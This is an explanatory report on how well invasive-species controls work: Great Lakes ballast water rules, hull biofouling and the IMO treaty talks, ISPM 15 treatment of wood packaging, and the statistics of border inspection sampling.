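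Ricciardi and MacIsaac compared how many alien species were newly found in each of three periods of equal length. Ricciardi gives the figures in *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, published in The Conversation.

| Period | Ballast rule for ships from overseas | New alien species found | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None for most of the period | 19 | 8 months |
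| 1994–2006 | Exchange, with ships declaring no ballast left out | 26 | 6 months |
| 2007–2019 | Exchange or flushing for all, every ship inspected | 4 | 39 months |

Discoveries fell by 85%, from 26 in the second period to 4 in the third. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the earlier period would occur by chance about once in 34,000 tries, assuming that discoveries are independent of each other. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and its timing fits the flushing rules. The rules did nothing about invaders already there. In 2022, official assessors still rated Lakes Michigan, Huron and Ontario as poor for zebra mussels and the closely related quagga mussels, according to Michigan Sea Grant's *State of the Great Lakes 2022 reports a refined look*.

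### Did the rule cause the fall?

Researchers usually find a new species some time after it arrives, so a count that ends in 2019 might miss a species that settled in 2018. But a constant delay does not make the count fall. If two species settle every year and each takes five years to find, researchers still find two a year, the ones that settled five years earlier. For the count to drop while invasions continued, the delay would have to grow or researchers would have to search less.

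Given late detection, researchers should have found more new species after flushing became compulsory than they did. With two new species a year and an average delay of five years, about ten would have been in the lakes but unnoticed at that point. Most of those should have turned up by 2019, yet researchers found only four new species from all sources. Either they had been finding invaders within about two years of arrival, or invasions had begun to slow before the rule was complete, or some of the unnoticed species died out or remain hidden. One of the last ballast invaders to be found, the bloody red shrimp, turned up in 2006. Even if later finds raised the third period's total from four species to ten, that would still be a fall of 62%.

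Reduced searching would be a more damaging explanation, since a species that nobody looks for is not counted. There is little sign that searching fell, and American agencies spent more on early detection in the lakes after 2010, which should have raised the number of finds. But search effort is hard to measure across fish, worms and microscopic algae, and higher spending on one group is only weak evidence of how hard people searched for the others.

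Ship traffic fell in the 2009 recession, but ocean-going ships kept using the Seaway. When the risk is low, the chance that a species becomes established is roughly proportional to arrivals, so traffic would have had to drop by about 85% to explain the result on its own. It is also possible that the most likely invaders from European ports had already arrived, but that would normally cause a gradual decline. The count instead rose between the first two periods and then fell sharply.

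The fall in invasions was also larger than expected. If ballast accounted for 65% of invasions and the rule stopped all of them while nothing else changed, other routes should still have delivered about nine species in the third period, but researchers found four. A shortfall that large has roughly a 5% probability of occurring by chance. Ballast may have accounted for more than 65% of arrivals just before the rule, or other pathways, such as the trade in live fish and plants, may have brought in fewer species at the same time. In the second case, part of the 85% fall would be due to something other than ballast policy.

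No comparable group of lakes was open to the same ships without the rule, which makes it harder to tell whether the rule caused the decline. McGill University, where Ricciardi works, acknowledged in a press release that other factors could have contributed but called ballast regulation the "overwhelming primary cause". In *Bending the Curve of Species Invasion*, Ricciardi (2023) writes more cautiously that cooperation between the two countries "apparently" reduced the rate. The cautious wording suits the evidence better, but the case is still strong because the rule acts on the route that brought most of the invaders, the biological mechanism is well understood, and an incomplete version of the same rule had failed for a known reason.

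### What the lakes cannot show about the treaty

The Great Lakes result does not measure the effect of the Ballast Water Management Convention. Canada and the United States required flushing under their own rules years before the treaty came into force, and most of the world's older ships did not have to meet D-2 until after the study ended. Flushing also works unusually well there because the ships sail from one body of fresh water to another across a salt ocean. Between two seaports with similar climates, exchange dilutes the harbour organisms but does not expose the ones left in the tank to water that kills them. Few countries could inspect every arriving ship, as the Seaway's inspectors do.

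It is also too early for a global count of new species to show much. D-2 has applied to the whole fleet only since September 2024, the phase without penalties continues, and many species that arrive now will go unnoticed for years. It would also be hard to attribute a decline in marine invasions to the ballast rules, because ships carry organisms on their hulls too. Measuring living organisms in discharged water would give an earlier answer. Governments could repeat surveys like Australia's in the same ports every few years, using the same methods and publishing the pass rates, to see whether fewer organisms were arriving.

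## How much of the shipping route is left open by organisms on hulls?

A ship that treats all of its ballast water can still carry alien species on its hull. Biofouling, the growth of organisms on submerged surfaces, may have moved more marine species around the world than ballast water has, yet no binding international rule covers it. The ballast treaty therefore leaves much of the shipping route open, and IMO does not expect a final draft of a treaty on hulls until 2029.

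### How growth builds up on a ship

A film of organic molecules and microbes forms on a clean hull within minutes of it entering the sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *As Gulf Crisis Continues, Biofouling Risks Multiply for Ships at Anchor* (2026). Bacteria and algae then thicken the film into slime. Barnacles, mussels, tube worms, sea squirts and seaweeds settle over the following weeks or months.

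Movement limits this growth. Fast-flowing water makes it hard for larvae to attach and tears off organisms with a weak grip. Most cargo ships also leave port too quickly to collect many new ones. Slow or idle ships lose this protection. Even on a busy ship, organisms grow in places that the current does not scour, such as the rudder, the side-thruster tunnels, and the sea chests, which are recesses in the hull where the ship draws in water for cooling and ballast. These "niche areas" are hard to paint, inspect and clean.

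Unlike larvae in a ballast tank, organisms on a hull may be adults, which can start a population without leaving the ship by releasing eggs or larvae in port. Mussels in a clump are also close enough to fertilise one another's eggs, which avoids one of the main problems of small populations. However, organisms on the hull are exposed to changes in temperature and salinity during the voyage.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 left more than 1,500 large ships idle in and around the Persian Gulf after 28 February. In mid-June 958 were still there, and 63% of those had been idle for at least 100 days. IMO guidance recommends prompt action after a lay-up of roughly 18 to 30 days. Tamburri, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Closure of the Strait of Hormuz may trigger a bioinvasion super-spreader event*, warned that these ships could spread species to ports around the world when they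 sailed. They recommended cleaning the hulls before departure but expected most ships to leave without it because the Gulf had too few cleaning crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Biofouling From Hormuz Shutdown Poses Major Invasive Species Risk*. By August many of the ships had sailed. The warning is a forecast, and any new populations could take years to find.

### How many species came on hulls?

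The most detailed global estimate is old. In *The relative contribution of vectors to the introduction and translocation*, a report for the Australian government, Hewitt and Campbell (2010) used more than 700 sources to list 1,781 marine species that were alien somewhere or of uncertain origin. They assigned possible vectors to over 98% of the species. They associated 55% with biofouling and 31% with ballast water. In surveys of 33 Australian ports, the shares were 60% and 24%.

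Almost nobody saw these species arrive, so Hewitt and Campbell inferred the vectors from the species' biology. A species that lives attached to hard surfaces could have come on a hull, and one that drifts in open water, even only as a larva, could have come in ballast water. Where they lacked information about a species, they used the traits of its genus.

Many species could have arrived either in ballast water or on hulls, because barnacles, mussels and tube worms drift as larvae and live attached as adults. An earlier study of Port Phillip Bay in Australia, whose method the global count largely followed, gave equal weight to every vector that could have carried a species and was in use when the species was first found. This convention is reasonable, but it does not show which vector was responsible.

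The share of alien species attributed to hulls could change a lot depending on how we count those that might have come either on hulls or in ballast. Suppose, as an invented example, that of 100 alien species, 40 could only have come on hulls, 16 only in ballast, 14 only by other routes, and 30 either on hulls or in ballast. Splitting the 30 equally gives hulls 55% and ballast 31%, the same as the global figures. If all 30 in fact came in ballast, hulls would account for 40% and ballast for 46%. Some species have also arrived more than once, by different vectors, so it may be a mistake to look for a single vector for each species.

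The estimate also covers centuries of shipping. Ships carried organisms on their hulls long before they began using water as ballast in the late nineteenth century. Modern ships are faster and have better coatings, but there are many more of them. The 55% figure is therefore a better guide to how existing alien species arrived than to how new ones are arriving.

A 2024 assessment by two Norwegian research institutes, SINTEF Ocean and NIVA, used a narrower count. It started with a world register of introduced marine species and kept only those classed as invasive that had probably travelled on hulls. This left 82 species, mostly worms, crustaceans and molluscs. The assessment excluded brackish-water species, and its list contains no microbes, so the true number is probably much higher. The count does not measure what share of all invasions came on hulls.

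Hulls probably matter less in the Great Lakes than on routes between seaports, because freshwater organisms on the outside of a ship have to survive the salt ocean on the way.

### Paint, inspection and cleaning

Shipowners rely mainly on anti-fouling coatings. Some paints wear away slowly as water flows past, exposing fresh biocide (a chemical that kills organisms). Silicone coatings are slippery, so organisms that settle on them fall off when the ship moves fast enough. Many products combine a slippery surface with a biocide. Since both methods depend on movement, a coating that suits a busy container ship may fail on a ship that spends months at anchor. Four shipowners' bodies told IMO in *Implementation of the 2023 Biofouling Guidelines by ships* (ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO, 2025) that the best coatings last five years or more if the yard applies them correctly and the ship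 sails as planned. Fenders, tugs and anchor chains can scrape them off sooner.

The poison in the paint can harm marine life too. Many ships once used paint containing tributyltin, which made female dog whelks grow male organs and stopped many of them from breeding. An IMO treaty that came into force in 2008 banned it, and governments later extended the ban to cybutryne, a weedkiller used in some paints. Copper, now the most common biocide, can also build up in harbours and harm algae and shellfish larvae.

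Owners have a financial reason to keep the main hull smooth, because growth increases drag and fuel use. The treaty's proposers cite one estimate that puts the net saving for a bulk carrier in equatorial waters at $6.5 million over five years, but it compares regular cleaning with no cleaning, and most owners do some cleaning. The incentive is weaker for niche areas. Mussels in a sea chest add little drag, though they can block the cooling water, so an owner who cares only about fuel could leave a breeding colony there. A legal rule is likely to make the most difference in these recesses.

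Inspectors look for growth using divers or remotely operated vehicles with cameras. Many companies decide when to inspect by tracking speed and fuel consumption. This method is likely to miss growth that causes little drag, and engine trouble can also slow a ship. Divers need clear water and good weather. MarineLink's *Vessel Maintenance Demands Rise, IMCA Urges Focus on Diver Safety* (2026) reports that, according to IMCA, the marine contractors' association, underwater work on ships has one of the highest death rates in the diving industry.

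Cleaning a hull can itself release alien species. Divers usually clean with brushes or water jets while the ship is at anchor, after heavy growth has formed. This can release live animals, eggs and fragments, and some seaweeds and colonial animals can regrow from a fragment. It also scrapes off paint, which pollutes the harbour and can make the hull foul faster afterwards. Some cleaning systems suck up and filter the debris, but they are not available everywhere, and equipment that works on a flat hull may not reach into a sea chest. Some ports therefore ban cleaning in the water, which can leave a dry dock as the only place to clean a fouled ship. The shipowners' bodies say the usual wait for one is three to six months.

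Wiping off slime before larger organisms can settle is safer. Manufacturers are developing devices that a crew could use at sea, but few are on the market. The shipowners want permission to clean this way without collecting the debris whenever a ship is more than 12 nautical miles from land. That seems reasonable for slime over deep water, but it would be much riskier for hulls with mature growth. Twelve miles is also far closer to shore than the ballast treaty's 50-mile minimum for exchanging water.

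### National rules

New Zealand was the first country to require all arriving ships to have clean hulls, under rules that became compulsory in May 2018. What counts as clean depends on the visit. A ship staying 21 days or more, or going beyond the approved ports of arrival, could have only slime and goose barnacles, which live on drifting objects in the open ocean and rarely settle in harbours. A ship on a shorter visit could also have small amounts of early growth, such as one type of barnacle or tube worm covering up to 1% of the main hull or up to 5% of a niche area. The limits are looser for short visits because the organisms have less time to breed in New Zealand waters.

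Ships send a report before arrival with evidence of how they have managed their hulls. Officials can assess most ships from their records, but the standard concerns the state of the hull, so a ship with perfect paperwork can still fail. If a ship fails, officials can direct it to have its hull cleaned or turn it away.

Australia puts more weight on process. An operator can comply by cleaning off all growth within 30 days before arrival, by following an effective management plan and keeping a record book, or by using another method the agriculture department has approved in advance. A plan and record book are easier to check than a hull, but this approach depends on the plan working. California also relies on documents, requiring a management plan, a record book and an annual report, according to The Maritime Executive's *The New Normal for Hull Husbandry*, an article by a hull-cleaning company.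 Brazil has gone further and allows only microbial growth, IMO technical expert Will Griffiths told the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset in *Laivojen rungoissa matkustavat vieraslajit uhkaavat ekosysteemejä ja elinkeinoja*.

There is little evidence about the effect of these rules. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 shipowners and operators by Jotun, a paint manufacturer, 41% said they had faced penalties over biofouling and 38% said a port had refused them entry. Jotun sells a product that helps owners comply, and the survey did not measure how many ships were clean. The most worrying result is that 49% said they avoided ports with strict rules. If those answers are accurate, national rules may protect the countries that adopt them partly by sending dirty ships elsewhere.

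### From guidelines to a treaty

Governments raised the problem of organisms on hulls at IMO in 2006, two years after they adopted the ballast treaty. IMO issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2023. The guidelines advise each ship to have a management plan and a record book, choose a suitable coating, and inspect and clean the hull. In a 2024 BIMCO survey, nearly half of the participants said they had changed their practices to apply the 2023 version, 77% had a plan and 74% inspected regularly. Companies that take part in such a survey probably manage their hulls better than average.

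In December 2024, Canada, Fiji, Finland, France, Mexico, Norway, Peru and South Korea proposed a binding framework for controlling organisms on hulls. They argued in IMO's *Development of a legally binding framework* (2024) that voluntary guidelines would have limited effect and that countries would keep adding conflicting local rules without a binding one. They also said that IMO's climate rules encourage owners to clean hulls more often to save fuel, which could spread more species if the cleaning is unregulated. SINTEF Ocean and NIVA had concluded that mandatory rules on cleaning and waste could strongly reduce the spread of invasive species, but this is an expert judgement, because there is no global rule to test.

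IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) reports that the committee agreed to start drafting a legally binding framework on biofouling and approved separate guidance on cleaning hulls in the water. The next dispute was about the framework's legal form. LISCR's *PPR 13 Meeting Summary* records that some delegations wanted to add biofouling to the existing rules on ships' air pollution and energy efficiency, which would have made use of the link between clean hulls and lower fuel use. ICS, the main shipowners' body, objected in its *Comments on the potential form of the legally binding framework* (2025) that those rules control harmful discharges, not the movement of species. It also opposed merging biofouling with the ballast treaty, because crews manage tanks and hulls so differently, and with the ban on toxic paints, because that covers only coatings.

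IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that a sub-committee recommended a standalone instrument on biofouling in February 2026 and that the environment committee accepted the recommendation in the spring. Norway's draft provisions include a biofouling certificate for each ship, a record book and a procedure for approving cleaning systems, according to Riviera (2026).

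Shipowners support a treaty because they want one set of rules instead of many, but they disagree with stricter regulators about its content. They want inspections triggered by risk instead of fixed dates, a phase-in period while cleaning services expand, and tolerance for minor damage to coatings. They also fear that frequent compulsory cleaning would delay ships if only a few ports allowed it, a serious concern given the shortage of cleaning services. Their request for higher limits on growth in some niche areas is harder to accept. They argue that the systems fitted there can kill organisms without removing them, but a rule that counted only living growth would deal with that problem without allowing more live animals where ships are hardest to clean.

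The sub-committee's drafting group is to report in January 2027, and a final draft is due in summer 2029. BIMCO (2025) expects ratification to take further time after that. The eight proposers cited two earlier treaties to show that drafting could take four to six years, but the ballast treaty came into force 13 years after its adoption, and the ship recycling treaty 16 years after. A similar delay would put the start of the biofouling rules in the 2040s. Even much faster ratification would come too late for the goal of halving the rate of new invasions by 2030, which the proposers gave as a reason for urgency. Until the rules take effect, binding limits on hull fouling will apply only in countries that have set their own.

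## Has treating wood packaging before export kept wood-boring insects out?

Since 2002, an international rule has required exporters to heat or fumigate wooden pallets and crates and stamp them before shipping them. The rule has probably kept many insects out, but its measured benefit in the United States is modest. Inspectors who checked goods at random there found live borers in the wood packaging of 0.34% of consignments just before the rule took effect, 0.13% while officials phased it in, and an average of 0.22% from 2010 to 2020.

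### How a beetle crosses an ocean in a crate

Thousands of insect species, most of them beetles, grow up inside trees. Their larvae tunnel through bark and wood for several months to a few years. If loggers fell the tree during that time, some larvae survive in the sawn boards. When a factory makes the boards into pallets for exported goods, the insects finish growing in transit or after arrival. The adults then chew out and look for a tree and a mate. Greenwood, Coyle and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring pest mitigation research and management associated with the global wood packaging*, trace this route from forest to scrapyard and judge that escape is most likely where people store used pallets outdoors.

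The emerald ash borer, a beetle from Asia, reached North America in the 1990s. It has killed millions of ash trees, and Meurisse (2019) puts the cost in the billions of dollars. Nobody saw it arrive, but wood packaging is the main suspected route. In *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States*, Haack and colleagues (2022) suggest how this could have happened. The beetle heavily attacked North American ash trees planted in China, and in the 1990s some of the dead and dying trees were probably made into crates and pallets.

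### Heat, gas and a stamp

The rule is International Standard for Phytosanitary (plant health) Measures No. 15, or ISPM 15. Its current text is *Regulation of wood packaging material in international trade* (2019), issued under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). The standard covers pallets, crates, cable drums and dunnage, the loose timber that braces cargo. Wood no more than 6 millimetres thick and plywood are exempt because they rarely contain live insects.

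Most treatment uses heat. In a kiln or steam chamber, every part of the wood, including the core, must stay at 56°C or more for 30 continuous minutes. The core warms last, so operators put sensors there or rely on earlier test runs that link air temperature to core temperature. Microwaves and radio waves heat wood from within, so the surface is usually the coldest part. For these methods, the standard requires 60°C for one minute throughout the wood, including the surface.

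The alternative is a poisonous gas, usually methyl bromide. The dose is the concentration multiplied by the time, and colder wood needs more. At 21°C or above, the minimum is 650 gram-hours per cubic metre over 24 hours, an average of 27 grams per cubic metre. Between 10°C and 16°C, it is 900 gram-hours. The gas penetrates thick timber poorly, so the standard bars it for pieces more than 20 centimetres across. Methyl bromide also damages the ozone layer, and the European Union no longer uses it on packaging. Governments approved a second gas, sulphuryl fluoride, in 2018.

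Heat and gas treatments give no lasting protection, and some insects can move into treated wood if it still has bark. Haack and Petrice found in *Bark- and wood-borer colonization of logs and lumber after heat treatment* (2009) that bark beetles could complete their development in treated boards with bark patches of 100 square centimetres, while longhorned beetles needed patches of 1,000. In 2009 governments therefore required debarked wood. A piece of bark may remain if it is less than 3 centimetres wide or covers less than 50 square centimetres.

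The exporting country's plant health agency decides which companies may treat and stamp wood, and must supervise or at least audit them. The stamp contains the IPPC symbol and codes for the country, the company and the treatment. It stays valid for the life of the pallet, provided nobody alters the pallet. If a repairer replaces up to about a third of the parts, the new pieces must be treated or processed wood, with a stamp on each treated piece. If more is replaced, the repairer must erase the old stamps, treat the whole pallet again and stamp it again.

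### Why treat the wood where it is made

The IPPC's *Guide to the regulation of wood packaging material* (2023) estimates that 80% of consignments in world trade include wood packaging. Much of it accompanies tiles, machinery or car parts, which plant health officers would otherwise have no reason to inspect. Companies reuse and repair pallets in many countries, so an importing government often cannot tell where the wood grew or which insects to expect. A treatment that kills most borers, whatever their species, does not require that information.

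Inspectors at the border have to find larvae hidden inside the wood. At an infestation rate of 0.2%, they would have to examine about 500 consignments on average to find one with borers, even if they never missed any. Treatment at the source applies to every pallet, including those no officer inspects. It also saves paperwork, because the stamp replaces a plant health certificate. According to the IPPC guide, such savings have generally more than covered the cost of treatment.

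The drawback is that the importing country has to trust that the wood was properly treated in a kiln it does not control. Under the standard, governments should accept stamped wood without further conditions unless they have a technical justification for adding them. No reliable test can show whether a piece of wood has been heated. In Britain, officers look instead for a missing or suspicious stamp, insect damage and mould, according to the Forestry Commission's *Tackling tree pests and diseases at our borders* (2022). If they find a problem, they can order the importer to pay for treatment, re-export or destruction.

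Mistakes can also happen after treatment. The IPPC guide describes a case in which a forklift damaged a stamped crate during loading at a port. The shipper, who did not know the rule, replaced it with an untreated crate, and the importing country refused the consignment because the new crate had no stamp. The country might not have caught an untreated crate with a false stamp.

### What American port records show

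Most countries record only the pests they find, so nobody can work out from their records what share of arriving wood was infested. The United States Department of Agriculture runs a programme that samples goods at random and also records clean consignments. It has covered wood packaging since October 2003.

Haack, Britton and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15*, used these records to compare the two years before the United States began applying the rule with the four years after. They left out Canada, whose packaging was exempt, and China, whose packaging the United States had regulated since 1998. They ran four comparisons, using two possible start dates for the rule, each with and without Mexico. The share of consignments that were infested fell by 36% to 52%, from 0.17–0.25% before the rule to 0.11–0.12% after. Only one of the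 four drops was statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold.

The sample was too small to reliably detect a modest change. The study had about a 96% chance of detecting a fall if the rule had cut infestation by 90%, but only a 38% to 62% chance if the cut was 50%. The rule therefore probably did not come close to eliminating borers compared with the years just before it, but it may have halved their number or done less. A study in Chile found a similar fall of 47%.

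The same paper also gives a much larger fall, of about 97%, by comparing the 0.11% rate with a 1989–1991 survey of sea containers in New Zealand, which found borers in 4.3% of consignments with wood packaging. That figure is a poor measure of what the standard achieved, because if 4.3% was typical of the world at the time, infestation had already dropped by about 95% before the United States began applying the rule. Some of that earlier drop may be due to exporters preparing for ISPM 15, and some to earlier national rules or to differences between the two surveys.

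The 2022 study extended the series to 2020 and included China. Inspectors had found borers in 180 of 87,571 consignments, or 0.21%.

| Period | Rule at American ports | Consignments with borers | Change from 2003–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Not yet in force | 0.34% | |
| 2005–2006 | Phased in | 0.13% | 61% lower |
| 2007–2009 | In force, no limit on bark | 0.18% | 47% lower |
| 2010–2020 | In force, with limits on bark | 0.22% | 36% lower |

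The last of these falls narrowly missed the study's 10% threshold. The gains also came from particular trades. On packaging around Italian tiles, the rate fell from 0.62% in 2003–2004 to 0.23% in 2010–2020, and on packaging from Mexico, mostly under fruit and vegetables, it fell by 85%. The rate did not fall significantly for general cargo in sea containers, where it stayed between 0.33% and 0.41% after the rule began, or for China, where it went from 1.26% to between 0.58% and 1.11%. These two results overlap, since China was the largest source of the general cargo and most of its infested consignments were in that category.

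If trade grows, the number of infested consignments can rise even as the infestation rate falls. Container traffic into the United States rose by 68% between 2003 and 2020. If the sampled rates held for all of that traffic, a 36% lower rate would mean about 8% more infested consignments in 2020 than in 2003, compared with 68% more if the rate had not fallen.

### Why the measured gain is small, and why it shrank

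Many exporters probably began treating wood before American officials enforced the rule. The United States had published its plan in 2003, and New Zealand, Australia and the European Union applied the standard earlier. By the last three months of 2005, 72% of inspected packaging already had the stamp. Early compliance lowers the infestation rate measured before enforcement, so comparing it with the later rate understates the effect of treatment. Suppose treatment prevents 80% of infestations and 70% of exporters already use it. The infestation rate before enforcement is then 44% of what it would be with no treatment, and full compliance lowers it to 20%. Researchers would measure a fall of only 55%, although the treatment prevents 80% of infestations. The problem is worse for China, because its exporters had been under American treatment rules for about five years when sampling began.

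Early compliance doesn't explain why the rate rose after 2006. Part of the rise may be chance, since the yearly rates were fairly steady apart from an unexplained surge in infested shipments of Italian tiles between 2015 and 2018. The mix of goods and countries also changed, with the sample covering 75 countries in 2003–2004 and 159 in 2010–2020. Some suppliers got worse. Inspectors found borers in one of 1,382 consignments from Costa Rica up to 2009, and in 17 of 2,555 afterwards. Inspectors may also have become better at finding insects.

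Some companies stamp wood that they have not treated, and no one knows how common this fraud is worldwide. American authorities can fine these companies and bar them from the programme. Faith Campbell, of the Center for Invasive Species Prevention, told Breakbulk (2021), a shipping trade publication, that about 97% of the infested packaging American customs officers found in 2010–2015 had the stamp. This is weak evidence of fraud, because more than 98% of all packaging entering the country was stamped. A pallet with a genuine stamp may also be infested because cold pockets or misplaced sensors in a badly run kiln left part of the load too cool.

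Some insects also survive correct treatment. Scientists developed the 56°C schedule to kill the pinewood nematode, a microscopic worm, and knew that some insects tolerate more heat. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers* describes how Haack and Petrice later heated naturally infested logs of ash, birch, oak and pine. A few borers in the oak and pine survived 56°C, but none survived 30 minutes at 60°C. The emerald ash borer did not survive 56°C. In an experiment reported in MacQuarrie's *Assessment of the Systems Approach for the Phytosanitary Treatment of Wood* (2019), ordinary milling removed more than 99% of these beetles before any heating, because they live mostly just under the bark. The current schedule therefore protects well against the emerald ash borer, which did the most publicised damage, and less well against species that live deeper or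 tolerate more heat.

Re-infestation has probably mattered less since the bark limits were introduced. In a 2006 survey at six American ports, Haack and Petrice found live insects under the bark of 1.2% of the stamped items that still had bark, but could not tell whether the insects had survived treatment or arrived later. After 2009, the share of consignments with any bark on their packaging fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. True bark beetles fell from 40% to 23% of the bark and ambrosia beetles that inspectors identified. The rest were ambrosia beetles, which bore into the wood itself, and a few of these can colonise wood without bark. The limits seem to have reduced the insects they targeted, but not the total.

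Finally, the records may understate the benefit, because officers note only whether a consignment contains borers, not how many. In a worst-case calculation cited in the 2022 study, a container of 44 heavily infested pallets could hold 1,672 ash borer larvae. If a container had only one such pallet and treatment had killed 95% of its larvae, it would hold about two. Officers would record each container as one infested consignment, though two larvae are far less likely than 1,672 to start a population. Few new wood borers seem to have established in the United States in the past decade, which fits this explanation, but new arrivals can go unnoticed for years.

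### The data that nobody collected

Governments began work on the standard in 1999, but the American programme did not sample wood packaging until late 2003, after the standard had been adopted. A useful baseline needed random sampling from the 1990s, continued with the same methods for years afterwards. Starting then would also have required fewer inspections, because changes are easier to detect when infestation is common. To have a 90% chance of detecting a halving of the infestation rate from 4.3%, researchers would need roughly 1,200 consignments before the rule and 1,200 after (using a one-sided test at the 5% level). To detect a halving from 0.2%, they would need about 26,000 before and 26,000 after, each more than four years of American sampling at the usual 6,000 inspections a year.

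Officers should also have counted the infested pieces and live insects in each consignment, and noted the treatment code and the size of any bark on each infested piece. Rechecking consignments that inspectors had passed would have shown how many borers they missed and whether that number changed over time. Because countries adopted the standard in different years, identical surveys in several of them could have separated its effect from general improvements in packaging.

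Raising the required temperature to 60°C would give governments another chance to measure the effect. The standard lets wood treated on an old schedule stay in use without new treatment or a new stamp, so pallets heated to 56°C and 60°C would circulate together for years. If the new stamp had its own code, inspectors could compare the two kinds of pallet at the same ports in the same months, without needing data from before the change.

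## What does border inspection catch, and what gets through?

The heat that kills beetles in a pallet would ruin cut flowers, salad leaves and living plants, so governments still depend on officers to search a sample of these goods, as they do for luggage and mail. The best measurements suggest that officers miss much of what they are looking for. In the United States in 2009, routine inspections caught about 28% of infested shipments of live plants. New Zealand has some of the strictest airport checks in the world, but about 1% of its air passengers still leave the airport with goods that break the biosecurity rules.

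### From manifest to release

An inspection usually begins before the goods arrive. The carrier or importer files a manifest of what is on board, where it came from and who will receive it. Officers use it to pick out goods, origins and companies that have caused problems before. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2026) describes how New Zealand officers began targeting low-value parcels that might contain Indian mangoes, which can carry fruit flies, after finding mangoes declared as housewares or clothing.

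Officers also check documents. Many plants and plant products need a phytosanitary certificate, in which the exporting country's plant health agency vouches for the goods. Exporters can obtain these certificates with false information. According to AgroSpectrum Asia, an Australian grape exporter was fined more than $1 million for submitting false or misleading papers to obtain certificates for shipments to New Zealand.

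X-ray machines and dogs help officers decide which bags and parcels to open. An X-ray image can reveal an apple in a suitcase but not a fly's egg inside the apple. Dogs can check a moving queue, and at Auckland Airport they screen nearly 80% of arriving passengers. *Border biosecurity interceptions for air passengers*, a preprint by Moran, Hanea and Robinson on 59,917 flights into the Australian state of Tasmania, estimated that one dog team intercepted 0.88 items per flight, compared with 0.50 for one inspector without a dog.

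Cargo officers then open part of the consignment at the port or at an approved warehouse. They shake flowers over a white surface, cut open fruit and look under leaves with a lens. If they find a pest, a specialist identifies it. The officers may release the goods if the species is harmless or already widespread. Otherwise they order the importer to treat the goods, destroy them or send them back.

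### How many boxes should an officer open?

If a share *p* of the units in a large consignment is infested and an officer examines *n* units at random, the chance of finding at least one infested unit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one arrival establishes has the same formula.

An officer who examines 600 units will catch a consignment infested at 0.5% about 95% of the time, but one infested at 0.1% only 45% of the time. Catching the second consignment 95% of the time would require examining about 3,000 units. If 0.1% of the stems in a consignment of 100,000 flowers carry pests and it passes inspection, 100 infested stems get through.

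The number of boxes an officer needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the shipment, unless the shipment is small. Yet inspectors long sampled a fixed percentage of each shipment. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) notes in its training material that examining 2% of every shipment gives an inconsistent level of detection. The table shows the problem for shipments in which 10% of the boxes are infested. The last column gives the sample size needed to catch such shipments at least 95% of the time, calculated with the hypergeometric distribution because officers do not examine the same box twice.

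| Boxes in shipment | Boxes opened under a 2% rule | Chance of catching the shipment | Boxes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 19% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 88% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 200 | over 99.9% | 29 |

Inspecting 2% of every shipment wastes effort on large shipments and misses most infestations in small ones. For many goods, American officers now use sample sizes based on the hypergeometric distribution. The random monitoring programme behind the wood packaging figures was designed to detect infestations above 10% with 95% confidence, according to Work, McCullough and colleagues (2005), in *Arrival rate of nonindigenous insect species into the United States*. A sample of 29 boxes meets that standard, but it would detect a 1% infestation only about a quarter of the time.

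The formula also assumes that the officer recognises every infested unit. An officer who notices only one in five infested stems has a 45% chance of detecting a 0.5% infestation, the same chance a perfect officer has of detecting a 0.1% infestation. Eggs, newly hatched larvae and plant diseases without symptoms are especially easy to miss.

The other assumption is that the sample is random. In practice, officers are tempted to open the boxes nearest the container door, and a dishonest exporter can load the cleanest boxes there. Insects also tend to cluster. Suppose 0.5% of stems are infested, all of them in one box out of every hundred, where half the stems carry insects. An officer who examines 600 stems by emptying 12 boxes of 50 has only an 11% chance of opening an infested box. Taking a few stems from each of many boxes would work much better, but it takes longer, and the flowers wilt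 while they wait.

### Measuring what arrives and what gets through

Leakage is the share of arriving items that still carry a pest after inspection. If the approach rate (the share of items that carry a pest on arrival) is *a*, officers inspect a randomly chosen share *f* of items, and each inspection catches an infested item with probability *d*, then leakage is *a*(1 − *fd*). With an approach rate of 5%, inspection of 2% of items and a detection probability of 80%, officers catch only 1.6% of infested items, and leakage is 4.92%. Inspection on this scale can reduce leakage further if officers target the items most likely to be infested or if the threat of inspection changes what people send.

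Governments can measure the approach rate by thoroughly searching a random sample of arrivals before the routine checks. The United States has done this since 1997 through a programme called Agriculture Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM). At most participating airports, officers pick 300 customs declarations a month and search all the listed travellers' bags by hand. At participating seaports, they pick two containers a week for each type of cargo. The newest figures are in APHIS's *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report*.

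| Pathway into the United States | What the random checks counted | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | Quarantine material | 8% | 9% |
| Private vehicles from Canada | Quarantine material | 14% | 20% |
| Private vehicles from Mexico | Quarantine material | 9% | 9% |
| Mail | Quarantine material | 1% | 1% |
| Fresh produce and flowers by air | Need for treatment, destruction or return | 5% | 7% |
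| Fresh produce and flowers by sea | Need for treatment, destruction or return | 5% | 3% |
| Wood packaging by sea | Need for treatment, destruction or return | 3% | 2% |

These percentages cover more than infestations. Quarantine material means farm goods that the rules restrict, such as fruit or meat in a suitcase, and most of it probably contains no pest. The cargo figures count any problem that required action, which is presumably why the wood packaging rate is so far above the 0.22% of consignments in which inspectors found live borers between 2010 and 2020.

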